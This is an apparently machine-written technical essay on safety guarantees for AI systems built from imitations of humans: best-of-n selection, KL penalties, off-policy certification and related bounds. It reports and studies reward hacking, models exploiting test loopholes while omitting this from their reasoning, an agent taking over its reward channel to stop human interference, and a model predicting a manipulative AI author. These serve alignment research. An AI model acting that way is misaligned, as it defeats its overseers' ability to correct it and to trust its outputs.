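Suppose the company has a perfect imitator of its payments clerk, with no learning error and no hidden agent. The imitator is as safe as the clerk, but it can attempt each invoice a hundred times, and the company uses only the best attempts. The attempts that the company keeps no longer follow the clerk's policy, even though the imitator itself is unchanged.

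### Selecting from a perfect imitator

One way to select is *conditioning*, which means drawing outputs until one meets a requirement $E$, such as a discount of at least £400. Let $h$ be the human's probability of harm and $p$ the probability that an output meets the requirement. Then

$$P(\text{harm}\mid E)=\frac{P(\text{harm and }E)}{p}\le\frac{h}{p}.$$

In the earlier invoice example, the clerk gets such a discount on about four invoices in a thousand, so conditioning can multiply the disaster rate by at most about 250. The increase reaches that limit because the fraudster's £2,000 offer also meets the requirement. Conditioning adds little risk when nearly all outputs qualify. If 99% do, it can multiply the probability of any harm by at most about 1.01. A quantilizer conditions on scoring in the top fraction $q$.

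Another way is best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ outputs. As in the earlier example of 100 draws, the result can be harmful only if one of the draws is, so its probability of harm is at most

$$1-(1-h)^n\le nh.$$

The same argument applies to any single output, so the likelihood ratio never exceeds $n$. It assumes nothing about the score.

Papers on best-of-n more often report the KL divergence from the original policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that it is at most

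$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Earlier papers treated this formula as the exact value, but the true divergence can be much smaller. If the clerk has only two equally likely responses, the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

The KL divergence can be small even when there is a ratio of $n$, because it averages the *logarithm* of the ratio. Making $n$ ten times as large adds only about 2.3 nats. The table shows what each measure guarantees for a clerk who causes one disaster per million tasks.

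| $n$, the cap on the ratio | KL at most | Disasters per million, from the ratio | Disasters per million, from the KL alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 nats | 10 | 129,000 |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 100 | 306,000 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 1,000 | 478,000 |

A company that knows how the selection worked can use the much tighter limit from the ratio.

The choice of measure also affects which method looks better. Beirami and colleagues compare methods by how often a selected output outscores a fresh, unselected one. They find that best-of-n does better than conditioning for the same KL divergence. But conditioning does better when both methods have the same cap on the ratio. With a cap of 100, keeping only the top 1% wins 99.5% of comparisons, while the best of 100 wins at most 99.0%. The cap matters more to a company worried about rare disasters.

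### Why selection favours errors that look like success

A learned imitator may also cause harm that the clerk never would. Let $\eta$ be the extra probability of harm from learning error, and let $p$ now be the probability that the *imitator's* output meets the requirement. The limit becomes

$$\frac{h+\eta}{p}.$$

With $h$ at one in a million, $\eta=0.0001$ and $p=0.001$, this is 10.1%, of which the clerk's own disasters account for only 0.1 percentage points.

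For example, the company generates a million attempts, 101 of which are disasters, and keeps the thousand whose records show a discount of over £1,000. If all the disasters appear in the records as discounts of that size, they make up about a tenth of what the company keeps. If disasters were just as likely as other attempts to qualify, the rate would stay at 101 per million.

Harmful errors often look successful. A real discount needs a supplier's agreement, while a false one needs only a wrong entry or a fraudster's promise. The requirement therefore removes only the errors that look like failures. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

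Filtering for safety has a similar problem. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a filter that gives each output a safety score between 0 and 1 and accepts scores of at least $b$. An unsafe output should score 0, so each one that passes adds at least $b^2$ to the filter's squared error. If the mean squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ and a share $q$ of outputs pass, the unsafe share of those that pass is therefore at most

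$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{b^2q}.$$

With $\varepsilon^2=0.0001$ and $b=0.95$, the limit is 0.02% if half of all outputs pass and 11% if only one in a thousand does.

Choosing the best-scoring output among those that pass can amplify the filter's mistakes. Suppose 1% of all outputs are unsafe but pass the filter, and these outscore every safe output. The best of 100 outputs is then unsafe 63% of the time, and the best of 500 is unsafe 99% of the time. For n outputs the probability is $1-(1-0.01)^n$, the highest that best-of-n sampling can reach at that 1% rate.

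### Experiments with best-of-n

Wachi and colleagues tested this with 714 harmful requests. For each request, they drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, removed those that the Llama Guard filter flagged as unsafe, and chose the one that the Beaver reward model scored highest. A separate classifier labeled 9.1% of the responses that passed the filter as harmful when only one was drawn per request, and 13.4% when the best of 256 was chosen.

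When they replaced only the reward model, using Skywork instead of Beaver, the figure fell to 6.8%. Skywork more often ranked a safe response above the unsafe ones that had passed the filter. Selection can therefore reduce harm when the score happens to favour safe outputs. Even with Beaver, the increase was far below the worst case. But unsafe responses were common from the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about one-in-a-million disasters.

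Other experiments measure quality instead of harm. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under conditions that best-of-n meets, the average true reward must follow one of four patterns as $n$ grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but only the rise followed by a fall is *reward hacking*, where further selection raises the measured score and lowers the true reward.

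To see which pattern occurs, they used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. They trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for the true reward, and in some runs they made 25% of the training labels wrong. In some of those runs, the true reward rose and then fell. They could avoid the fall by choosing $n$ well or selecting less strictly, but their tuning method requires a sample of true rewards. A company could collect such a sample for discounts, but the sample would probably contain no disasters.

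*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-n falls short of a better policy, and two terms in the bound explain the rise and fall. One shrinks as $1/n$, because more draws are more likely to include a good output. The other grows as $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary outputs. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second term is 0.1 at $n=100$ and 1 at $n=10{,}000$, ignoring constants.

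How much any selection method can gain depends on *coverage*, meaning how likely the original policy is to produce the outputs that the better policy would. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the likelihood ratio of the better policy to the original, averaged over the better policy's outputs. This average, $C$, equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence and is high when the original policy seldom produces those outputs. They prove that when $C$ is at least 16, no method can guarantee a shortfall below $\tfrac14\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$.

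Their own method limits the chi-squared divergence, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as $n$ grows. They compared it with the best of 8,192 answers from the small model Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics problems. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single answer, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-n gained 13.1% and their method 12.4%. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for best-of-n on these problems, and finds that a method that penalizes unusual answers improves steadily.

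Limiting the chi-squared divergence bounds harm as before, but with the filtered imitator in place of the human. If 0.1% of what passes the filter is unsafe and the divergence is at most 1, the selected outputs are unsafe at most 3.3% of the time, whatever $n$ is. The method can't remove the original 0.1%. In the Skywork test, a chi-squared method chose harmful responses 8.7% of the time, more often than plain best-of-n did.

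Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-n using a different measure of success. They measure how often a response beats another in a comparison, since reward models usually learn from comparisons. By this measure, best-of-n is optimal with a well-chosen $n$, though a large $n$ can still lead to reward hacking. The measure suits a chatbot better than a payments office because, under it, losing the reserve is only one lost comparison, so a system could win 99% of comparisons and still cause a disaster in the rest.

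### Selecting and retraining, again and again

The company could also train a new imitator on the selected outputs and then select from *its* outputs. Even if every imitator is perfect, the ratios multiply, so after $k$ rounds of best-of-n an output can be up to

$$n^k$$

times as likely as it is for the clerk. With an unchanged score, repeated selection comes close to this limit for the best outputs, since the best of ten draws that are each the best of ten is simply the best of 100. With $n=10$, the limit on the clerk's one-in-a-million disaster rises to one in a thousand after three rounds. After six rounds, it rules out nothing.

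Conditioning compounds only if the company keeps making the requirement stricter, for example by keeping only the best tenth of each generation. If the requirement stays the same, every output of a perfect second imitator already meets it.

If each round of training also adds up to $\eta$ of new harm, the limit becomes

$$n^kh+\eta\,(n+n^2+\dots+n^k).$$

With $n=10$, $\eta=0.0001$ and three rounds, this is 11.2%. Most of it comes from the first imitator's errors, which all three selections can amplify.

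Fresh records of the clerk's work slow this growth if the company doesn't select among them. Suppose they make up a share $f$ of the training data in each round and imitation is perfect. If the current imitator's probability of harm is $b$, the next one's is at most

$$fh+(1-f)\,n\,b.$$

With $n=10$ and half the data fresh, harm can still grow about fivefold per round. To be sure it stops growing, the company needs more than 90% fresh data. At 95%, each new imitator causes at most 1.9 times as much harm as the clerk, and its selected outputs cause at most 19 times as much. The fresh data also dilutes any improvement from selection.

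A commenter on the online post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested that gradual retraining might be safer than asking for something extraordinary at once. The company would always ask for fairly good work, and the standard for "fairly good" would gradually rise. The post's author thought this seemed better than directly asking for a superhuman model, but found it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a very dangerous system. The $n^k$ limit supports this caution, because the guarantee weakens by the same total factor whether the company takes one large step or many small ones.

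### Asking for what no human has done

Prompting is also a kind of conditioning, since the model continues the text as if somebody had written the prompt. *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) argues that prompting a language model amounts to quantilizing with $q$ equal to the chance that a human would write that prompt, so any guarantee is very weak. This is true if all we know is how rarely human text in general is harmful. If we also know how people behave after a particular prompt, and the imitator is close to them there, we don't need to divide by the prompt's probability. For example, the clerk may find an invoice easy to handle even if its text is rare.

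We have no such knowledge for a prompt that asks for a result no human has produced. Suppose the prompt is a ledger that shows the clerk saving the company £1 million in a day. A clerk might really do this once in a trillion tasks and forge such a ledger once in a million. A perfect imitator that continues the ledger is then almost certainly imitating a forger. If the harm is forgery, $h$ and $p$ are both about one in a million, so the bound $h/p$ is practically 1 and rules out almost nothing. If the imitator is imperfect, the bound becomes uninformative even for requirements that are less rare. If $\eta$ is one in ten thousand, errors alone could account for every output that meets a requirement rarer than that.

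In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of text and worry that, when asked to solve a hard research problem, it may predict an AI's answer instead of a human's. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a computer. Similarly, a model may assign a high probability to a brilliant research paper having been written by an AI, possibly one that wants to manipulate the reader, and would then predict what such an AI would write.

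Let $a$ be the probability that the model gives to a malign AI already existing that would fake whatever the prompt describes. Let $r$ be the probability that humans produce the same thing. The chance that the model continues the text as the AI is then approximately

$$\frac{a}{a+r}.$$

If $a$ is one in a million, this chance is 0.1% for a result that humans would produce once in a thousand cases, 50% for once in a million and 99.9% for once in a billion. Prompts about the future can describe a world where AI progress has stalled, for instance because a disaster destroyed chip factories. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that no such description can lower the probability that a malign AI *already* exists and is faking the evidence.

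Cohen and Hutter's earlier argument about stories suggests one reply, that a model with human knowledge can't write a superintelligence's plan well enough for it to work. Hubinger and colleagues answer that it would still be unwise to trust a human researcher who was trying their best to act as a malign superintelligence would. Their evidence that models predict AI authors is slight. GPT-3.5 ended an essay about AI by stating that an AI had written it, but they note that its later training may have encouraged this. When they asked for the author at the start of the essay, the model gave a human name.

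They also warn against feeding one output back as the next prompt. A year of research that appears overnight is less likely to be human work than research that took a year, and each repetition makes the history less likely. They prefer to split a problem into parts and give each part to the model separately. This keeps every prompt fairly plausible, though more runs create more chances for one to go wrong.

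Hubinger and colleagues expect careful prompting to produce, at best, work that some conceivable group of humans could do. Within that range, they suggest trying increasingly demanding prompts and stopping when the results no longer improve. Beyond that point, a more demanding prompt makes a human author less likely without improving the results.

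## Does a penalty for departing from a learned imitator restrain a reward-seeking agent?

The company could train the imitator to produce better outputs instead of picking out its best ones. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself so that rewarded actions become more likely. The reward, like any other stated goal, is usually incomplete, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from a base policy, typically the model that training starts from.

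### How the penalty works

Let $b$ be the base policy, $m$ the agent and $r(y)$ the reward for output $y$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, in which training maximizes

$$\text{expected reward}\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,b).$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of each nat of divergence. The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, uses to explain how flawed rewards do damage:

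$$m(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,b(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

($Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.) The agent keeps the base policy's options but multiplies each one's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. The table applies the formula to the earlier invoice, where a fraudster promises a £2,000 discount. The base policy is the clerk's, and the reward is the promised discount.

| Price $\beta$, per nat | Disasters per million invoices | Divergence from the clerk |
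|---|---|---|
| £400 | 146 | 0.005 nats |
| £200 | 20,700 | 0.22 nats |
| £100 | 997,000 | 13.8 nats |

A penalty doesn't cap the divergence, because the agent will accept any penalty if the reward is large enough. If the fraudster promised £4,000, the disaster rate in the middle row would rise from 2% to 99.8%.

A fixed budget is safer because the earlier KL limits apply. With a budget of 1 nat, the agent can raise the clerk's one-in-a-million disaster rate to at most 9.5%, and under any finite budget, it cannot cause a disaster that the clerk would never cause. Making an event of probability $p$ certain uses $\ln(1/p)$ nats of the budget.

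### Close to the imitator, far from the human

Nobody can calculate the clerk's probabilities, so in practice the base policy is a learned model that imitates the clerk. When closeness is measured by KL divergence, the agent can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the clerk, while the agent is far from the clerk. The *triangle inequality* rules this out for ordinary distances, but KL divergence doesn't satisfy it. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a two-outcome example in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*.

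Suppose the clerk never causes a disaster, the imitator causes one on one invoice in a thousand, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{clerk}\,\|\,\text{imitator})=0.001,\quad \mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{imitator})=0,\quad \mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{clerk})=\infty.$$

Ordinary training makes the first divergence small, and the budget limits the second. However small both are, the third can be infinite. An agent that uses its budget can do much more harm than one that copies the imitator. With a budget of 1 nat, it can cause a disaster on 22% of invoices, and with 6.9 nats, on all of them.

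Even after this failure, the imitator's own disaster rate still limits the agent's. If the imitator caused only one disaster per million invoices in every situation the agent could reach, a budget of 1 nat would again limit the agent to 9.5%. The paper's main theorem gives a reason why even an ideal imitator can't be that reliable in new situations.

### Why reward-seeking is cheap after something new happens

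The theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, which weights every possible program by the Solomonoff prior. Trusted humans take the first actions, and the inductor predicts how they would continue. An agent then maximizes a utility function $U$, subject to a limit on how far it diverges from these predictions over the rest of its lifetime.

Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, such as the arrival of invoice number 100 million. Write $K(\cdot)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Once $E$ happens, for any level of expected utility below the best achievable, some policy exceeds that level while diverging from the imitator by at most

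$$\Delta=K(E)+K(U)+K(z)+d\ \text{ bits}.$$

Here $z$ is a number that a search uses to decide when its result is good enough, and $d$ is a constant for the code that runs the search. (A bit is 0.69 nats.) The proof constructs the policy as follows.

1. Take any program on the learner's list. Write a second version that behaves identically until $E$ happens, and then searches for a policy with the required utility and follows it.
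2. The second version needs at most $\Delta$ extra bits, each of which halves its starting weight, so that weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
3. Until $E$ happens, both versions make the same predictions. No amount of data can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When $E$ happens, the switching versions of all the programs therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight, and all of them now predict the reward-seeking policy.
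5. The imitator thus gives every course of action at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio never exceeds $\Delta$ bits, and neither does its average, the KL divergence.

The switching programs resemble the deviating candidates that an imitator might contain. If $\Delta$ is 20 bits, they can have as little as a millionth of the weight, so a company that only samples from the imitator will rarely see the behaviour they predict. A reward-seeking agent can search for that behaviour and produce it with certainty, at a KL divergence of about 14 nats from the imitator.

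The agent incurs this penalty only once, however long it then acts. It can also copy the imitator without penalty until $E$ happens, which saves the whole budget for later. Because $\Delta$ does not depend on how careful the humans were, the policy stays within the budget even if they would never have acted that way.

Cohen and colleagues call the constant $d$ small, since it covers a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements. Suppose, less generously, that $\Delta$ is 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. A lifetime budget of 10 nats might then exclude the policy, but it would also leave the agent little room to improve on the imitator. A small budget for each task allows far more in total. At 0.01 nats per invoice, a system that handles ten million invoices a day accumulates a budget of 693 nats in about ten minutes.

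The theorem shows that the penalty does not stop the agent from getting near-maximal reward, but the claim that pursuing such reward is harmful needs a separate argument. The paper considers an agent whose rewards come through a channel that people control. If the only way to secure nearly maximal reward forever is to take over that channel and stop people from interfering, a near-optimal policy does so. The best policy might be harmless for a narrow job with a well-chosen goal.

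### Why more training data hardly helps

With more records, some events no longer count as new, so the agent has to wait for a more complicated one. But the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows extremely slowly. The paper illustrates this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event in your life last month with the simplest one in your second month of life.

More data adds little protection. Step $T$ has never happened before, and writing $T$ down takes roughly $\log_2 T$ bits, so increasing the records from a billion to a trillion adds only about 10 bits, or 7 nats, to the penalty for switching at the next step. An agent can reduce the penalty further by waiting for a round number, which has a shorter description. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than *any* computable function that tends to infinity,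 including the logarithm of the logarithm of $T$. However, the agent may have to wait a very long time for that event, possibly longer than its life.

### The silent teacher

In an experiment reported in 2024, the researchers tested whether something similar happens with a real language model. They used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, whose lines also came from Mixtral. After each student reply, another model scored how positive the reply sounded, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

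The base policy was Mixtral itself. With a fixed penalty per token, either the agent found a high-reward strategy and ignored the penalty, or the penalty stopped it from learning at all. The researchers therefore built a network that enforces a KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 or 20 nats.

The agents tended to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and it uses so few tokens that many more replies fit into one conversation. The agents used much of their allowed divergence from Mixtral on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies.

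GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of conversations and judged the original model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. Doubling the length of the conversation without increasing the total budget left the share of empty messages about the same at 10 nats and raised it at 20. A smaller divergence per token therefore didn't make the agent more like the original model.

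A budget of 10 nats lets an agent adopt behaviour that the base model, Mixtral, would show in one conversation in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond with repeated silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you", so they infer that the agent was further from the people who wrote the training text than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but nobody measured it, and the training text may contain broken transcripts with one speaker's lines missing.

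The experiment supports one part of the theory, that an agent can redirect an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show, for only a small penalty. It doesn't test the theorem's claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple because a short program can find it by search, since silence is simple for a different reason. The agents also didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and the result was a rude teacher rather than a catastrophe. The evidence comes from six agents, after the researchers discarded a seventh that earned much less reward.

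A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues compared the silent teacher to *adversarial examples*, images that look normal but contain small changes that make a classifier fail. The commenter suggested applying the penalty to summaries of a conversation as well as to its tokens, because a summary of the silent lesson would probably look odd.

### Later tests and changing practice

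Two studies from 2026 varied the penalty on newer models. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to earn high scores from a judge model, then had a stronger model score the results. They tried no penalty and four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. The agents showed similar reward hacking at every setting, as scores from the training judge rose while scores from the stronger model fell.

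In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models on programming tasks with loopholes that let a program pass without solving the problem. The instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to use them under most of the penalty weights tested (0, 0.005 and 0.02). Models trained with the higher penalty more often exploited a loophole without mentioning it in their written reasoning, which may be a side effect of the penalty.

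These studies show that penalties of ordinary size often fail to stop reward hacking, but they don't test the theorem. Both used a penalty instead of a fixed budget, and their base policies were models that had already been trained further, not plain imitators of people. Neither could show whether staying close to a real human would have worked better.

A penalty also can't separate good departures from bad ones. Moya and colleagues give a reason. Suppose an automatic checker accepts two groups of answers, one correct and one wrong. Swapping which group is correct would not change anything the training process records, so a rule that uses only those records, such as a KL penalty, can't reliably make the wrong group rarer without sometimes suppressing the correct one. They propose having someone audit a sample of the accepted answers, which reduced errors and increased correct answers in their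 tests.

Developers have begun to use the penalty less. The 2025 conference version of Cohen and colleagues' paper still states that all cutting-edge language models are KL-regularized to a purely predictive model. But *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open system for training models to reason at length, omits the penalty because training is expected to move the model far from its starting point. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites DAPO and another example of success without the penalty, and calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad reward without repairing the reward.

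Other developers keep the penalty but update the base policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) recommends periodically replacing it with a recent copy of the agent, because the penalty otherwise comes to dominate training and progress slows. The triangle inequality fails here too, so the agent's divergence from the first base policy can exceed the sum of its divergences at each stage. Suppose the agent may diverge by 1 nat from each base policy, and the first base policy causes one disaster per million tasks. In the worst case, the disaster rate is 9.5% after the first stage, 68% after the second and 100% after the third.

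### Staying close to a pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the base policy instead of the penalty. They would use the imitator that asks for help, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading candidates gives it. Call this probability $\ell(a)$. If the human's true policy $h$ is among the leading candidates, then $\ell(a)\le h(a)$ for every action, and so

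$$\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,\ell)=\sum_a m(a)\ln\frac{m(a)}{\ell(a)}\;\ge\;\sum_a m(a)\ln\frac{m(a)}{h(a)}=\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,h).$$

Any agent within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the human. The switching programs no longer help the agent, because one leading candidate that rules out an action is enough to put that action beyond the limit. If the human would never take over the reward channel after invoice 100 million, the true policy gives that action zero probability, and no finite limit on divergence allows it.

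The researchers describe the change as replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The change has several drawbacks.

First, an agent may have no way to act that keeps the penalty low. If the lowest probabilities add up to $1-\theta$, acting every time incurs a penalty of at least $-\ln(1-\theta)$ nats. They added up to 0.78 on the earlier invoice where three candidates disagreed, so the penalty for acting there is at least 0.25 nats. An agent with a total limit of 10 nats would reach it after 40 such invoices. The agent must therefore be able to decline, and ideally a human takes over when it does.

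The repair also restores only a guarantee relative to the human, and KL only weakly limits actions the human takes rarely. If the clerk causes one disaster per million tasks, an agent within 10 nats of the clerk can still cause one 76% of the time. The guarantee is strong for actions the human would never take, provided the true policy stays among the leading candidates.

Nobody can yet compute this imitator for a realistic task, so no experiment has tested the proposal. The consensus sampling of Kalai and colleagues suggests a similar method that can be computed. Suppose the company trains several imitators, takes the lowest probability that any of them gives each output, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If they added up to $Z$ before rescaling, an agent within $k$ nats of the rescaled distribution is within $k+\ln(1/Z)$ nats of every imitator. At $Z=0.05$, the extra term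 is 3 nats. But this compares the agent with the best imitator, not with the clerk, and it fails if all the imitators share an error.

Finally, staying close to human behaviour limits what an agent can achieve. The paper describes the expected performance as only "decently superhuman". One LessWrong commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another answered that rewards don't reliably extend to unfamiliar situations either. The first commenter replied that people can judge results they couldn't produce, such as a cure for malaria, even when no person would take the steps that led to them. This seems right for results that are easy to check, though a plan that produces a cure can still be harmful.

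### Do trained networks behave like the ideal imitator?

Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of their negative results is their reliance on Solomonoff induction. They defend it as a model of extremely careful, open-minded reasoning, so a problem that arises with it is a warning about systems that reason more and more carefully. They also cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that neural networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

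The proof assumes that the imitator reserves some probability for every switching program and keeps predicting the reward-seeking policy once that policy has begun. A preference for simplicity alone doesn't guarantee this. A trained network doesn't contain a list of all programs, and it may be confidently wrong in a new situation. If it gives the reward-seeking policy far less probability than the ideal learner would, the penalty restrains the agent more than the theorem suggests.

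The total penalty depends heavily on whether the agent incurs it only once or at every token. If a harmful plan takes 100 tokens and the network gives each one a probability of one in a million, the penalty is 1,382 nats. It is small only if the network recognises the pattern after a few tokens and predicts the rest. Mixtral did this for silence, which is about the easiest pattern to continue. Continuing a plan to take control of a reward channel would require much more knowledge and skill, because the network would have to predict each competent next step. A more capable imitator could continue such a plan better once it had begun, so improving the base model could make the penalty less effective.

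## Can records of human decisions certify a policy that does better?

A limit on divergence or on the likelihood ratio doesn't require anyone to measure harm, so it has to allow for the worst case. But the payments clerk's company often has records of what the clerk did and how each invoice turned out, such as whether the payment arrived late or earned a discount. The company can therefore choose a confidence level, say 95%, and replace the clerk's policy only if the records show at that level that the new policy is no worse.

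### Estimating a policy that nobody has run

The records show the results of the clerk's choices, while the company wants to know the results of different ones. *Importance weighting* bridges the gap. Let $r(a)$ be the outcome of action $a$ on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The new policy's average outcome is

$$\sum_a m(a)\,r(a)=\sum_a h(a)\,\frac{m(a)}{h(a)}\,r(a).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the clerk's own actions. The company can estimate it by multiplying each recorded outcome by the likelihood ratio of the action taken.

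Suppose that on one kind of invoice the clerk emails the supplier to ask for a discount 10% of the time and otherwise pays in full. In 1,000 records, the clerk sent 100 emails and got 60 discounts. A discount counts as 1 and no discount as 0, so the clerk's average is 0.06. A proposed policy would email half the time, which is five times as often, so each record with an email gets a weight of 5. The estimate for the new policy is $60\times5/1{,}000=0.30$.

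### Propose, test, and accept or fall back

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, give a complete procedure based on such estimates. The user sets a required performance level and an acceptable error probability $\delta$.

1. Put a fifth of the records in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate policy. Among the policies that seem likely to pass the test, choose the one with the best predicted performance.
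3. Weight each outcome in the test set by the candidate's likelihood ratio for the whole task, and take the average.
4. Subtract a margin for chance, so that the result lies below the candidate's true performance with probability at least $1-\delta$.
5. If the result reaches the required level, return the candidate. If not, return "no solution found".

The procedure then returns a policy below the required level with probability at most $\delta$. If the 1,000 invoices are the test set and the company wants 95% confidence, a standard $t$-test subtracts about 0.06 from the estimate of 0.30. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the weighted outcomes have a known range, subtracts 0.19. Both results are above the clerk's 0.06, so the new policy passes.

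The test set must play no part in choosing the candidate. If the company tested two policies on the same records and accepted whichever passed, its chance of error could be as high as $2\delta$, and a search usually covers far more than two policies. Repeating the whole procedure also raises the chance of error. The original paper bounded the total chance of error over any number of rounds at $2\delta$. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects this bound to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds. At 95% confidence, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything.

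### How large weights ruin the estimate

For a task with several steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If a task contains ten choices like the one above, a record in which the clerk emailed every time would have a weight of $5^{10}$, or almost ten million. The new policy would send five or more emails in 62% of tasks, but the clerk does so in only 0.16%, so one or two of 1,000 records would have to represent most of what the new policy does. Hoeffding's inequality would subtract about 378,000 from the estimated average, even though the true average can't exceed 1.

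*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an example of this problem from a simplified, 20-step version of the mountain car task. Over 100,000 recorded attempts, the weighted outcomes averaged 0.191. The largest was about 316, but in principle one could have reached 2.5 billion. At 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower limit of −5,831,000 on the mean, and an inequality that also uses the observed variance gave −129,703.

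Their own method gave a lower limit of 0.154. It replaces every weighted outcome above a threshold, about 100 in this case, with the threshold. This cannot raise the average, so a lower limit on the new average is also a lower limit on the old one. The method uses a twentieth of the data to choose the threshold and the rest to compute the limit.

Capping the largest weighted values works only for good outcomes. If the company weighted harms instead, capping would make it underestimate the harm. Actions that the clerk never took cause a similar problem, because they have no records and so add nothing to the estimate. This is safe if the company adds up good outcomes, since it then underestimates the new policy, but a company that adds up harms would count those actions as harmless. To certify safety, the company should therefore give a task 1 point if it ends without harm and 0 if it doesn't.

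### Copying the clerk where records are thin

Another method, from Laroche and colleagues' *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), counts how often each action appears in each situation. If an action has fewer than $N$ records in a situation, the new policy must give it the same probability as the clerk does. Among the other actions, the policy can move probability toward those that look best in a model of the environment estimated from the records.

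A simple case shows why this limits the loss. Suppose each task is a single decision with an outcome between 0 and 1, and $M$ combinations of situation and action have at least $N$ records. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the recorded average for every one of them is within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2N}}$$

of the truth. The new policy moves probability only between these combinations, and only toward a better recorded average, so it can lose at most $2\varepsilon$ for each unit of probability it moves. With $N=1{,}000$, $M=100$ and 95% confidence, $2\varepsilon$ is about 0.13.

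The method avoids multiplying weights over many steps, which is what makes importance weighting fail. But it depends on a model of the environment. Importance weighting needs no such model, and its guarantees extend to environments with infinitely many situations. A threshold of 1,000 records also does not protect against rare disasters. If an action leads to disaster once in 500 tasks, there is a 14% chance that 1,000 records of it contain no disaster.

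Later work relaxes the rule or tightens the bound. According to *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), a variant called Soft-SPIBB restricts the search less and has a looser guarantee, but safely finds better policies in experiments. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) proves a bound that depends on the number of combinations with at least $N$ records, so more data about combinations that remain below $N$ doesn't loosen it. Its version for continuous situations uses evidence from nearby records and assumes a limit on the resulting error. This is close to assuming that similar invoices call for similar actions, and it has the same weakness when a single digit changes which action is right.

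*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) combines copying with a final test. The learner abstains where it is unsure, and the baseline policy decides instead. The test then puts a lower limit on the difference in performance between the learned policy and the baseline. This suits the clerk's company because its estimate of the clerk's own performance is also uncertain. In simulations with more than 2,000 repetitions, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline no more than 5% of the time, as intended.

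### Conformal Policy Control

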